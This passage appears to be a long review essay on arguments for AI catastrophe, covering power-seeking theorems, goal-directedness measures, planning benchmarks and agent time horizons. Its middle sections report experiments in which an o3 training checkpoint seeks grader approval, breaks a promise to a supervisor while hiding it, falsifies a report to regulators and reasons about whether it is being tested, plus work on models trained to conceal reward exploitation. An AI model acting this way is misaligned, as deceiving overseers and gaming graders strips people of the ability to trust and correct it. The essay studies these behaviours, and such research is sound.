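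Thorstad objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and that Turner and colleagues offer little argument that such behavior would lead an agent to disempower humanity. An agent could want more options in order to save the whales.

In his next objection, the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this would work, and developers have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike and ignore how many there are. But in that second case, it is hard to see why the number of states should matter to the agent when the alternative is shutdown.

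Thorstad also doubts that we can learn which reward functions training would produce by counting the possible ones. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers on paper and add any number of other crimes to the list, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber.

These objections seem right about the theorem. To draw conclusions about real systems, its supporters would have to address how developers train those systems. An earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that theorists often make their agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so.

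But Thorstad may be asking for more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, while premise 4 is about *some* deployed systems. A few very capable systems with bad goals might be enough, although a world with many well-behaved systems might be better able to contain them. Bales and colleagues note that people might deliberately give a system power-seeking goals, in which case we wouldn't need instrumental convergence to explain its behaviour.

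One of Thorstad's arguments depends on a conversation. Russell imagines a machine whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It answered no, adding that its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

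This is reasonable evidence against one old picture of AI, in which a machine takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people mean by it. But it is weak evidence about what GPT-4o would do, as any other chat would be. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by saying so. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine might understand a moral reason without acting on it. An alarming answer from a chatbot would be no better as evidence of its goals.

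### The charge of anthropomorphism

Other critics think the idea of a power-seeking machine comes from looking at people. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) introduces a paper by Milton Mueller, who rejects the idea of general intelligence in a machine and argues that "doomer" scenarios wrongly attribute human-like goals, desires and motives of self-preservation to machines. The journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes a similar complaint about instrumental convergence. Its example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew when they decide to disconnect it. The article argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but nothing similar has shaped AI.

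Risk theorists have sometimes invited this criticism. Omohundro said in his lecture that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and even the word "drive" suggests hunger or fear.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out their tax return. Most people do it anyway, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. A machine could avoid shutdown for the same kind of reason. His paper begins with a warning against anthropomorphism, and one of his examples is people who credit ELIZA with intelligence.

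This reply shows that the argument doesn't need a machine with human feelings. The chess robot's calculation included a number of games and a probability, but no fear of death. Thorstad also describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent drains a region whenever it expects to gain more by spending the resources elsewhere, without any hostility towards anyone living there.

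The reply is less successful against a different version of the charge. The calculation works only if the machine has a goal that reaches into the future, compares its actions by their effect on that goal, and counts its own shutdown as a loss. A machine whose goal is to "play well whenever somebody asks for a game" loses nothing by being unplugged overnight. An intelligent system need not have lasting ambitions, though it is easy to assume it would because people often pursue theirs across many situations. Human Progress says that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under external control. This may well be true, but premise 3 is about whether developers can reliably design them properly.

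Omohundro argues that advanced systems will come to have consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thinks a system that can improve itself would therefore remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like the rational agent of economic theory. Bostrom is more cautious, because removing inconsistencies takes effort and an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit them loses little by keeping them. Even perfect consistency wouldn't determine whether the system wanted to play chess forever or only when asked.

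The critics are wrong if they mean that optimization requires a human psychology, but they are right that supporters of the catastrophe argument can't simply assume a machine with lasting goals. Inferring humanlike motives from humanlike conversation is an even clearer case of the mistake Mueller describes, and Bostrom's remark about ELIZA suggests he would agree.

Language models complicate matters, though, because they learned from human writing. Bostrom says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives. A language model is very different from a copy of a brain, but it can play characters who fear death, and its training text presumably includes discussions of HAL. If a model playing such a character could act through a scaffold, it might resist shutdown because the character would, without any calculation about its goals.

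### Routes that need little machine agency

An attack requires a goal, a plan and the ability to carry it out, but a machine doesn't have to supply all three. People chose the target and planned the attack for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. An AI system that was better than any expert at designing biological viruses could help someone kill enormous numbers of people without having any aims of its own. Such a catastrophe wouldn't depend on Carlsmith's premises about unintended power-seeking, because the user would intend the harm.

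Humanlike conversation matters more on this route, since many plans depend on deceiving people. A con artist who spends 15 minutes on each target can speak to about 30 in a working day, while software could hold thousands of such conversations at once. Bales and colleagues mention that a superintelligent system could gain power through sophisticated misinformation campaigns, but a human group could run such a campaign using a system that had no goals. In the San Diego games, a model convinced people for several minutes that it was a person, which is direct evidence that software can deceive people in conversation.

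Conversation tests are much weaker evidence about extinction than about fraud and propaganda, which can do terrible damage without threatening the survival of the species. In an attack with an engineered virus, the hardest part is probably the biology and the laboratory work. An attacker might also have to persuade a supplier to ship a restricted material. A convincing impersonation could help with that, but the attacker would still have to make the virus.

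Ordinary fluency may matter more than passing for human. Someone who can't program can describe what they want to a chatbot in plain words and ask questions when something goes wrong. This makes expert abilities available to many more people, including some who would misuse them, and it works just as well if the user knows the chatbot is a machine.

People could also lose control gradually by handing over decisions. Bales and colleagues suggest that people may voluntarily give AI systems significant power because the systems are useful, for example when a military lets AI control its drones. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Suppose a water company uses an AI system to suggest pump settings, which an engineer approves. After a year without mistakes, the company lets the system make small changes itself, and later all of them. The engineers who knew how to run the pumps by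 hand retire. Every step saves money, but by the end nobody can check the settings or safely take over.

In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Shehu describes a slow shift of this kind in who can verify decisions. Shehu's main concern is how quickly people and institutions can take in new AI abilities while keeping meaningful oversight. The computer scientist Julian Togelius also considers a machine takeover the lesser risk. In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, he warns of a society that hands so much of its thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence". Neither warning is a prediction of extinction. For these changes to cause extinction, people would have to depend on AI for things they can't live without, and then be unable to take back control when something went badly wrong.

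Language ability could speed up this kind of delegation, because people find it easier to rely on a system that explains itself well. ELIZA's users credited it with understanding after a short exchange, and people have far more reason to credit a modern model with it. If the system's explanations were clear and reasonable enough, the water company's engineers might stop checking the pumps. Whether it could pass a Turing test wouldn't matter, because the engineers would know all along that it was a machine.

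## Direct tests of whether a language model pursues a goal

The water company could ask its system what it was trying to achieve, but the engineers had stopped checking the pumps because the system gave clear and reasonable answers, and another such answer would give them no new kind of evidence. Researchers have instead tried to infer a system's goals from what it does.

### Predicting a system from its goal

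Most of these attempts start from the *intentional stance*, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in a 1987 book of that name. Taking this stance means assuming that something has certain beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act rationally on them. People do this when they play against a chess computer, because they couldn't trace the program's steps in time. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

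The strategy fails with ELIZA. Someone who credited the program with a therapist's curiosity would predict its replies much less accurately than someone who had read its script. The strategy works better with the slangy student in the San Diego games, because assuming that she wants to seem relaxed probably predicts her messages quite well. But that assumption predicts only her messages. A goal that matters outside the chat should also help to predict what a system does when its circumstances change.

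In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single repeated choice, the measure comes to

goal-directedness = average of log₂(probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the actual choice) − log₂(1 / number of options)

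The prediction assumes that the system pursues the goal with the reliability that best fits its behaviour. Suppose a cat chooses between two covered bowls, one containing fish. If the cat picks the fish 90% of the time, the best prediction assigns 90% probability to the fish and 10% to the empty bowl, and the score is 0.53 bits. A cat that always picked the fish would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

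A cat with a blocked nose would also score badly, however much it wanted the fish, so the measure doesn't separate a system's effort from its ability.

### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, one of MacDermott's co-authors, later helped to develop a measure that separates effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

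GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Here R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from acting at random, and R_full is the average score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. The measure is 1 for a model that makes full use of its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts, testing the model on each part separately, and simulating a player who has exactly the abilities measured and always uses them.

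In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks on a simulated table. It types commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b". The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The model can measure a block any number of times and is told that repeating a measurement helps. For a 9 cm block, averaging nine readings reduces the typical error from about 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm.

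In the separate test, the model only has to find the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. The simulation then takes the blocks from the tower task, adds one of those errors to each true height, and stacks the two blocks with the largest resulting heights. R_full is the average true height of 10,000 towers simulated this way.

An example with invented numbers shows how the score works. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm, so choosing at random gives an average of 16 cm. Given the model's accuracy in the separate test, the simulation builds the 17 cm tower 80% of the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 16.8 cm. If the model's own towers average 16.4 cm, then

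GD = (16.4 − 16) / (16.8 − 16) = 0.5

A second model might also average 16.4 cm but measure so badly that the simulation predicts 16.4 cm for it too. It would score 1 because it did as well as it could, while the first model, whose towers were equally good, did not.

The full evaluation has four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
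| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, while a fifth of actions go wrong at random and random Wikipedia passages interrupt | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

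Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three, four or five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that required measuring were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The models usually fell short by measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one combined game, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have without taking any more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block in the experiment. Yet in a game where it only had to build the tallest tower,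 the same model took ten readings and found the best pair.

A model's goal-directedness could differ a lot from its performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers in isolation but no better than the other models at the whole task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

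The experimenters also checked whether the models were simply losing track of a long conversation. They led the Gemini models through the task one part at a time without clearing the earlier text. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so conversation length can't fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still did far worse than its measuring ability would have allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

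These scores are for models from early 2025, and later models may use their abilities much more fully. The study also left out "thinking" models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. The method works only if a model understands how the parts of a task fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood this, though in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

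The same formula gives a rough estimate for the San Diego games, where GPT-4.5 won about half as often without its persona as with it. If its win rate with the persona represents its full ability, and a witness typing random letters would almost never win, its goal-directedness without the persona was about 0.5. But if GPT-4.5 couldn't have worked out the persona's writing style on its own, the win rate with the persona overstates its ability, and 0.5 understates its goal-directedness.

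The score also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and this limit matters more to the argument about catastrophe. Developers may also have trained the model to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one reading might be pursuing those goals very well. Premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument concern aims that nobody asked for, and testing for those requires a different design.

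### Separating the grader from the user

Such an aim could come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

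*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. It is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. The boat that circled for points instead of winning its race was reward-hacking, but *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) points out that it wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward model. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it might appear well behaved on a programming task when it refrains from cheating only because it reasons that a grader would catch it.

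To tell the two kinds of model apart, the experimenters change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. They do this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, because a capable model might not believe a claim written into its prompt, or might recognise the test. In one of the documents, the head of OpenAI tells staff that double quotation marks are a commitment and not just a matter of style.

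Quotation marks are useful here because a program in the language Python can put text in single or double ones and will run the same either way. The experimenters make two copies of a model. One learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks while users prefer double, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of programs with single quotation marks in the first copy − share in the second copy

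A model that follows the grader will have a positive gap, and one that follows users will have a negative gap. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate.

An earlier version of the test, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Giving two parties directly conflicting preferences rules out this inference.

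Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the test identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of problems, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't taken hold well. This is plausible, but the mixed results leave the method less certain.

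Stronger support comes from two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. For one programming habit, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

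### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

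Højmark and colleagues then tested the model on a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't complete its programming task without the tool. One copy has learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other has learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

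| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the model's odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early one, so it had not simply become more dishonest. Like the driver in Yudkowsky's airport example, who changes route to reach the same destination, it changed its behavior to get the grader's approval. This is much better evidence of a goal than anything a witness could type in a Turing test.

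The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators. The experimenters considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the change.

Still, this is one training run, on mostly short tasks, without the safety training that a public model would have. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark's team had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method gave reliable results, and they warn that a failure on a new model could just mean the recipe doesn't suit it.

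If the o3 result is right, a capable language model picked up an unintended aim during ordinary training. This strengthens the case for Carlsmith's third premise, that systems without unintended power-seeking will be much harder to build, because the earlier evidence came from simple game-playing systems. But seeking a high score is very different from seeking power. The definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal, and only the second would need a goal that outlasts the task.

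### Why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

If o3's attempts tend to score higher when they include thinking about the grader, training will make such attempts more common, even if nobody at OpenAI rewarded the thinking itself.

Suppose a model works out what the grader wants in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.8 points on average while the others earn 0.6. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward. After one round, the share of grader-guessing attempts rises to about 13%, and after eight rounds it is more than half. Biologists describe the same process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

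change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reproductive success / average reproductive success

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this equation for reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. Its predictions closely matched how traits changed in the language models they trained. They call the effect hitchhiking because a trait can spread by occurring alongside whatever the grader rewards.

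Varied training could explain why reward-seeking would beat more specific tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several AI organisations, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings. A trick for passing one kind of programming test earns no reward on a geometry problem, but working out what the grader rewards can help with both. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

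Developers can't easily avoid this pressure, because varied training makes models useful for many things. The theory gives no reason to expect a reward-seeking model to sound different in conversation.

### What models say about their goals

In one run of the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint planned to tell the supervisor, "I promise to never use the edit_file tool." It made the promise, used the tool, and didn't mention it. In its written reasoning, which the supervisor couldn't see, it had already described this as deception. Someone who read only the conversation would have seen a clear but false statement of intent.

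Nothing suggests that Gemini 1.5 Pro was hiding anything when it remarked that it should probably measure the blocks again. It may be easier for a model to produce good advice than to follow it. In Højmark's early experiments, models likewise answered direct questions about the invented documents correctly, but often didn't apply those answers when they wrote programs. A model's statements can therefore be a poor guide to its actions even when it has no incentive to mislead.

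Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it doesn't catch everything. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

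Developers can also train a model to conceal its goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit flaws in how automatic graders score answers while hiding that it does so, so that people who audit AI systems can practise on it. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that it arises without such training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) addresses that question more directly, reporting behaviour consistent with hiding a separate agenda in controlled tests of several companies' leading models. These tests mostly use artificial situations and don't show how often models misstate their goals in everyday use.

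### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model's actions instead of its words doesn't help much if the model can detect who is evaluating it. When the experimenters stated the conflict between grader and users in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test in one example and wrote its program the way users preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its program would count as evidence of loyalty to users, even though its reasoning was about pleasing the grader.

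Training on invented documents is meant to avoid this problem, but it may stop working as models improve. Højmark and colleagues warn that a more advanced model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its goal. Their method also compares only the parties the experimenters thought to include, so a model could be following an aim that none of the documents mention.

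Even the late o3 checkpoint considered that it might be in a test before it broke its promise. It noted from the documents that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, and reasoned that if the exercise was testing for broken commitments, it should admit that it couldn't finish the task. It then concluded that the grader would only run the program to see whether it worked, and used the tool.

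## Planning, long tasks, and how a chat model becomes an agent

The late o3 checkpoint could break its promise only because the experimenters had connected it to a file-editing tool. A language model on its own produces only text. To change a file or book a coach, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that turns its text into actions.

### A journey to Lisbon, one step at a time

According to van Duijn and colleagues, the scaffold builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls the tools and records what has happened, repeating these steps until the task is done.

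Suppose someone gives such an agent the two sisters' problem, which is to reach Lisbon by noon on Saturday despite the train strike. The scaffold puts together a text containing the request, descriptions of a tool that searches timetables and a tool that books tickets, and the exact format for using each one. It sends this text to the model, and the task might go like this:

1. The model writes a line in the agreed format asking for Friday's trains. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the end of the text: no trains, because of a strike.
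2. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which now writes a request for ferries and coaches. The search finds a ferry that docks at six in the evening and a night coach that leaves at seven.
3. The model asks how many seats the coach has left before it books anything, since a ferry ticket would be useless if the coach were full. There are four.
4. The model asks the booking tool for a ferry ticket and gets an error, because it left out the passenger's date of birth. It finds the date in the original request and tries again.
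5. The model books the coach and writes a summary with no tool request in it. The scaffold treats this as the end and shows the summary to the user.

At every step, as in a chat, the model continued a text that it received in full. On long tasks this text can become too long for the model to take in, so many scaffolds shorten the earlier part or save notes to a file.

| Part of the agent | Where it comes from |
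|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | The language model |
| The goal | The user's request |
| The ability to act | Tools that the scaffold connects |
| Memory of earlier steps | The growing record, summaries and saved files |
| Carrying on after each step | The scaffold's loop |
| Money, passwords and accounts | Whoever runs the agent |

A programmer can write a basic agent loop in an afternoon, and enthusiasts put GPT-4 into such loops in the spring of 2023. Those agents often repeated themselves or lost track of the task. Part of the trouble is that the risk of failure grows with each step. If each step has a 95% chance of going right and a single mistake ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A model that gives sensible travel advice can therefore still be too unreliable to be much use as a travel agent.

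### Rewarding the whole attempt

Developers made the steps more reliable partly through reinforcement learning on long tasks. The grader scores only the final result, for example by running the finished program, so training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including steps with no immediate benefit. Checking the coach before paying for the ferry is one such step, like climbing the slide in Legg and Hutter's playground example.

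This training weakens the argument that a language model only imitates. A model trained purely on human writing learns what people say about plans, whether or not the plans worked. A grader that runs the program rewards only what worked, including methods that no person wrote down.

Reinforcement learning also helps to explain why progress has been uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not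 be general.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

From 2022 to 2024, several prominent researchers argued that language models could not plan at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his argument on the way the models write. If each new word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then

probability that an answer of *n* words is correct = (1 − e)^n

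LeCun argues that the probability of an answer being correct falls towards zero as the answer gets longer, so a model that writes one word at a time can't be trusted with a long plan.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, tested models with PlanBench, a set of planning problems his group built. It includes Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 produced working plans for only about 12% of problems on average. Models did even worse when the Blocksworld actions were given unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. Renaming the actions doesn't change the logic, so it shouldn't affect a system that works out the answer. The group concluded that the models were mostly retrieving material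 from their training data. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues recommended using models to suggest plans for other software to check.

This was a fair conclusion at the time, but the results soon changed. In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 98% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about 53% of the disguised ones.

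PlanBench soon became too easy to settle the argument, since its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including moving freight and pushing boxes around a warehouse, so that no model could have seen the answers. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan and failed any that contained an illegal move. For comparison, the researchers ran the competition's winning programs, which search for plans by conventional methods and cannot converse. They also tested a disguised version of the problems, in which random strings replaced all meaningful names.

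| System | Problems solved, of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the best conventional planner on the ordinary problems and almost as well on the disguised ones. In four of the eight areas, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the disguised puzzle, so it might have been recalling a familiar strategy. But it never recognised the puzzles in the other four areas, and it lost only seven problems there, the same number as in the first four. Recall therefore can't account for most of its success.

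GPT-5 also produced one correct plan of 1,729 steps. By LeCun's formula, a system would have to make a mistake on no more than about one step in 2,500 to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. The formula isn't wrong, but it doesn't account for a model noticing its own mistakes. A model that reasons before answering can try a move, see that it leads nowhere and go back.

The general claim that language models cannot plan is now false. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also describes a dramatic shift in the field since the early studies. Reasoning models still write one word after another, the feature LeCun objected to, though a skeptic could object that they are a different kind of system. Conventional planners are still far better at finding the *shortest* plan, and they usually need only a few seconds on one ordinary processor, while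 the language models need clusters of specialised chips. Gemini also solved fewer than half as many problems as the best planner in one area, directing planetary rovers.

The Turing-test results show no such leap. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about two months after GPT-4.5 and trained neither to reason at length. GPT-5 solved ten times as many planning problems as GPT-4.1, yet judges in San Diego took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5. These figures suggest that a judge could easily miss a huge improvement in planning. They don't show that better planners are less convincing, because the games differed in length and no model took part in every test.

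### Looking inside for a plan

A plan in a model's written reasoning is easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether the model also plans silently while choosing its next word.

Anthropic researchers tested this with rhyming verse in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The model could have improvised until the last word and then looked for a rhyme, or it could have picked the rhyme first and written the line to lead up to it.

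Both methods could produce the same line, so a reader couldn't tell from the verse which one the model had used. The researchers instead broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular word or idea. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

Finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. This is good evidence that the model planned the ending, at least in the sense that a chess engine plans, and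 chose the earlier words to reach it.

The plan was for a single word less than a line away. The researchers studied a simplified copy of the model that reproduces only part of its computation, and said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has used this method to trace a plan for a day's work.

Silent planning may depend on a model's size. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) pointed out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that a model's computation for the current word could help with later words by accident, because whatever helps with one word often helps with the next few. On ordinary text, this explained the behaviour of the small models they studied better than deliberate preparation did, although preparation increased in larger models.

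### Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

These tests measure little of the second half of planning, which is revising a plan when circumstances change. In Blocksworld, a block always goes where the hand puts it. Agents working on real software get unexpected errors all the time. The best-known measure of how well they handle them comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

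METR's *time horizon* expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it. METR hires skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

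probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 49 minutes. The curve through those two points predicts that it would complete a 10-hour task about 37% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures, from METR's data, for several models:

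| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

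METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is much closer to the sisters' situation than anything in a chat.

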